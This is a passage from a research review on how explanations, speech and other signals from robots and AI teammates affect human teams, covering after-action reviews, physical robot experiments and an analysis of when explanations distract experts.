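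The null result seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that a confidence figure greatly improved people's decisions about a scouting robot's advice, but the results probably differ because the explanations contained different information. People could tell from the scouting robot's confidence figure when its advice might be wrong. Silva and colleagues wrote their explanations by hand to support whatever the assistant suggested, including its mistakes, so the explanations gave people little help in spotting a wrong answer.

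This experiment studied how people take advice on a questionnaire. There was no shared task and nothing for a robot to do, so it can't show how the same formats would affect a human-robot team working together.

### Explaining after the task instead of during it

If explanations distract people from the work, they can be given afterward. Military and medical teams already hold after-action reviews, where they go over a mission or training exercise to find out what went wrong and why. Gu, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, built a tool that lets a person hold such a review with a software teammate in Minecraft.

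The tool plays back the episode from both players' viewpoints, side by side, with markers on the timeline where the agent made a decision. The person can pause and type a question, which goes to GPT-4 along with a mission description, an event log and the current time in the video. For example, if she notices that the agent kept chopping wood when she already had enough for the whole house, she can ask which phase of its decision tree it was in and use the answer to plan the next round.

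This setting suits detailed explanations much better than live play does. The decision trees that didn't help novices during a build might be useful between builds, when no teammate is waiting for materials. Singh and colleagues used pictures to explain a robot's failure when no shared task was under way, and the pictures didn't slow people down. Players who could edit their teammate's decision tree between rounds of Overcooked also improved.

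Gu and colleagues have not yet shown that their tool helps. They propose an experiment in which people build a house three times, with or without a review after each round. The researchers would plant faults in the agent's perception, decisions or movements and check whether people can tell which went wrong. This is a good design because it would measure both understanding and team performance in the same people.

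The language model is the main risk. It receives only the log, not the video, so it can't reliably answer questions about anything the log leaves out. Gu and colleagues cite two earlier attempts to explain robots' logs with language models, and both had trouble with accuracy. A review also comes too late for a person who needs to know whether the arm is about to move.

### What happens with physical robots?

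Games are useful for this research because every participant can have the same partner and the software records every action. But a collision in Overcooked only delays play by a second or two, and players don't have to hear over a noisy machine or keep their fingers clear of it. The few experiments with physical robots come closer to measuring what a workplace needs, though most test signals simpler than an explanation of a policy.

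In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people watched a robot and told it to stop when it made a mistake. They stopped it after 9.47 seconds on average when its eyes displayed extra information, and after 10.32 seconds when it had plain eyes. Stopping the robot 0.85 seconds sooner is a small improvement, but it could matter if the robot is reaching for the wrong object.

Speech did better in one medical experiment than in the Overcooked kitchen. In the realistic clinical simulation described in *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (2025), people reported less mental demand and effort when the robot spoke than when it used non-verbal cues, because spoken prompts helped them find items without stopping to interpret a signal. *Help or Hindrance* (2025) examined how speech and lights from a robot cart affect workload and perceived usefulness when a medical team treats a patient in the laboratory. A hidden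 operator controlled the cart, so this kind of experiment can show what a well-informed robot could say but not what a learned policy would.

The content of the speech probably matters more than the setting. The clinical robot told people where to find something they needed, whereas the Overcooked agent told people what it was doing, which they could usually see.

*When May I Help You?* (2026) tested a humanoid robot in an escape room with two human partners. It compared a robot that spoke only when one of them addressed it with one that also spoke up unprompted. The second robot interacted with people much more, but its teams had a lower success rate (71.42% against 92.86%). The difference is only descriptive, and the percentages could reflect as few as 10 and 13 successes out of 14. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that more communication helps a team.

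It is also harder to measure how well people understand a robot when the robot is physical. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), 15 people used a game controller to steer a real arm towards one of two small boxes, 8 cm apart. The arm helped, and moved in a way meant to reveal which box it had inferred the person wanted. In the simulated version, the researchers paused halfway to ask people questions about the robot. They dropped these questions for the real arm because stopping it in mid-movement would have disrupted the interaction and put people at risk. They still measured control effort and efficiency, and collected ratings of how intuitive the arm was and how well people had collaborated with it. To find out whether people understand a physical robot, researchers may have to question them before and after the task, or infer it from their actions, such as their use of the stop command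 in *Mirror Eyes*.

### Why are the results so mixed?

Paleja and colleagues attribute the way explanations hinder experts to the attention they demand. Reading an explanation takes time, and an expert who can already predict the robot gains little from it. The same display could therefore help one person and hinder another. Suppose reading the arm's screen takes 2 seconds per hand-over, and each badly timed hand-over wastes 10 seconds. Reading the screen then saves time only for someone who would otherwise mistime at least one more hand-over in every five, and at exactly one in five it only breaks even.

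| Over 20 hand-overs | Newcomer | Experienced worker |
|---|---|---|
| Badly timed without the display | 8 | 2 |
| Badly timed with the display | 2 | 1 |
| Time saved | 60 s | 10 s |
| Time spent reading | 40 s | 40 s |
| Net effect | 20 s faster | 30 s slower |

On this account, expertise matters mainly because it makes the explanation redundant. This account also fits the finding that experts were slower still when the display contained more. The workload ratings don't support it, since people in neither game reported a heavier load with explanations. But glancing at a screen can take time without feeling like effort, so people may not report it in a questionnaire after the task. A better test would be to show some people an equally long message irrelevant to the task. If experts slow down just as much, attention is the cause; if not, the explanation itself may be disrupting a routine that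 already works.

Whether an explanation is redundant depends on the task as well as the person. In Minecraft and Overcooked, people can see most of what their teammate is doing. Wang and colleagues' participants couldn't see inside the next building, and the robot's confidence gave them information they needed and couldn't get any other way. The clinical robot's prompts did the same. Across these studies, explanations improved decisions or reduced effort most clearly when they contained information that the person lacked and could act on at once. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, but a designer can apply it before building anything by asking what the person would do differently after hearing the message.

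The balance between helping and distracting the same person could change over an hour. Fernandes and Sardinha describe an experiment by Zhang and others in which a human secretly played the AI teammate. Participants wanted the teammate to speak up unprompted, but too many messages distracted them, especially once the team had settled into a pattern. A fixed six-second gap between messages doesn't account for this. An agent could instead send fewer messages as its partner gets better at anticipating it, and send more again when its policy changes.

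Abandoned subtasks are a separate problem, because an announcement is unreliable if the policy drops the subtask a moment later, whatever the announcement's timing or format. Fernandes and Sardinha recommend a high-level policy that commits to a subtask for longer than one step, together with a model of the human partner. However, an agent committed to fetching an onion may keep going after its partner has already fetched one. A simpler option would be to leave the policy alone and announce a subtask only after the agent has picked it for ten steps in a row, or one second. This would filter out the briefest switches, but it would also delay warnings such as "moving around you", which are useful only if they come immediately.
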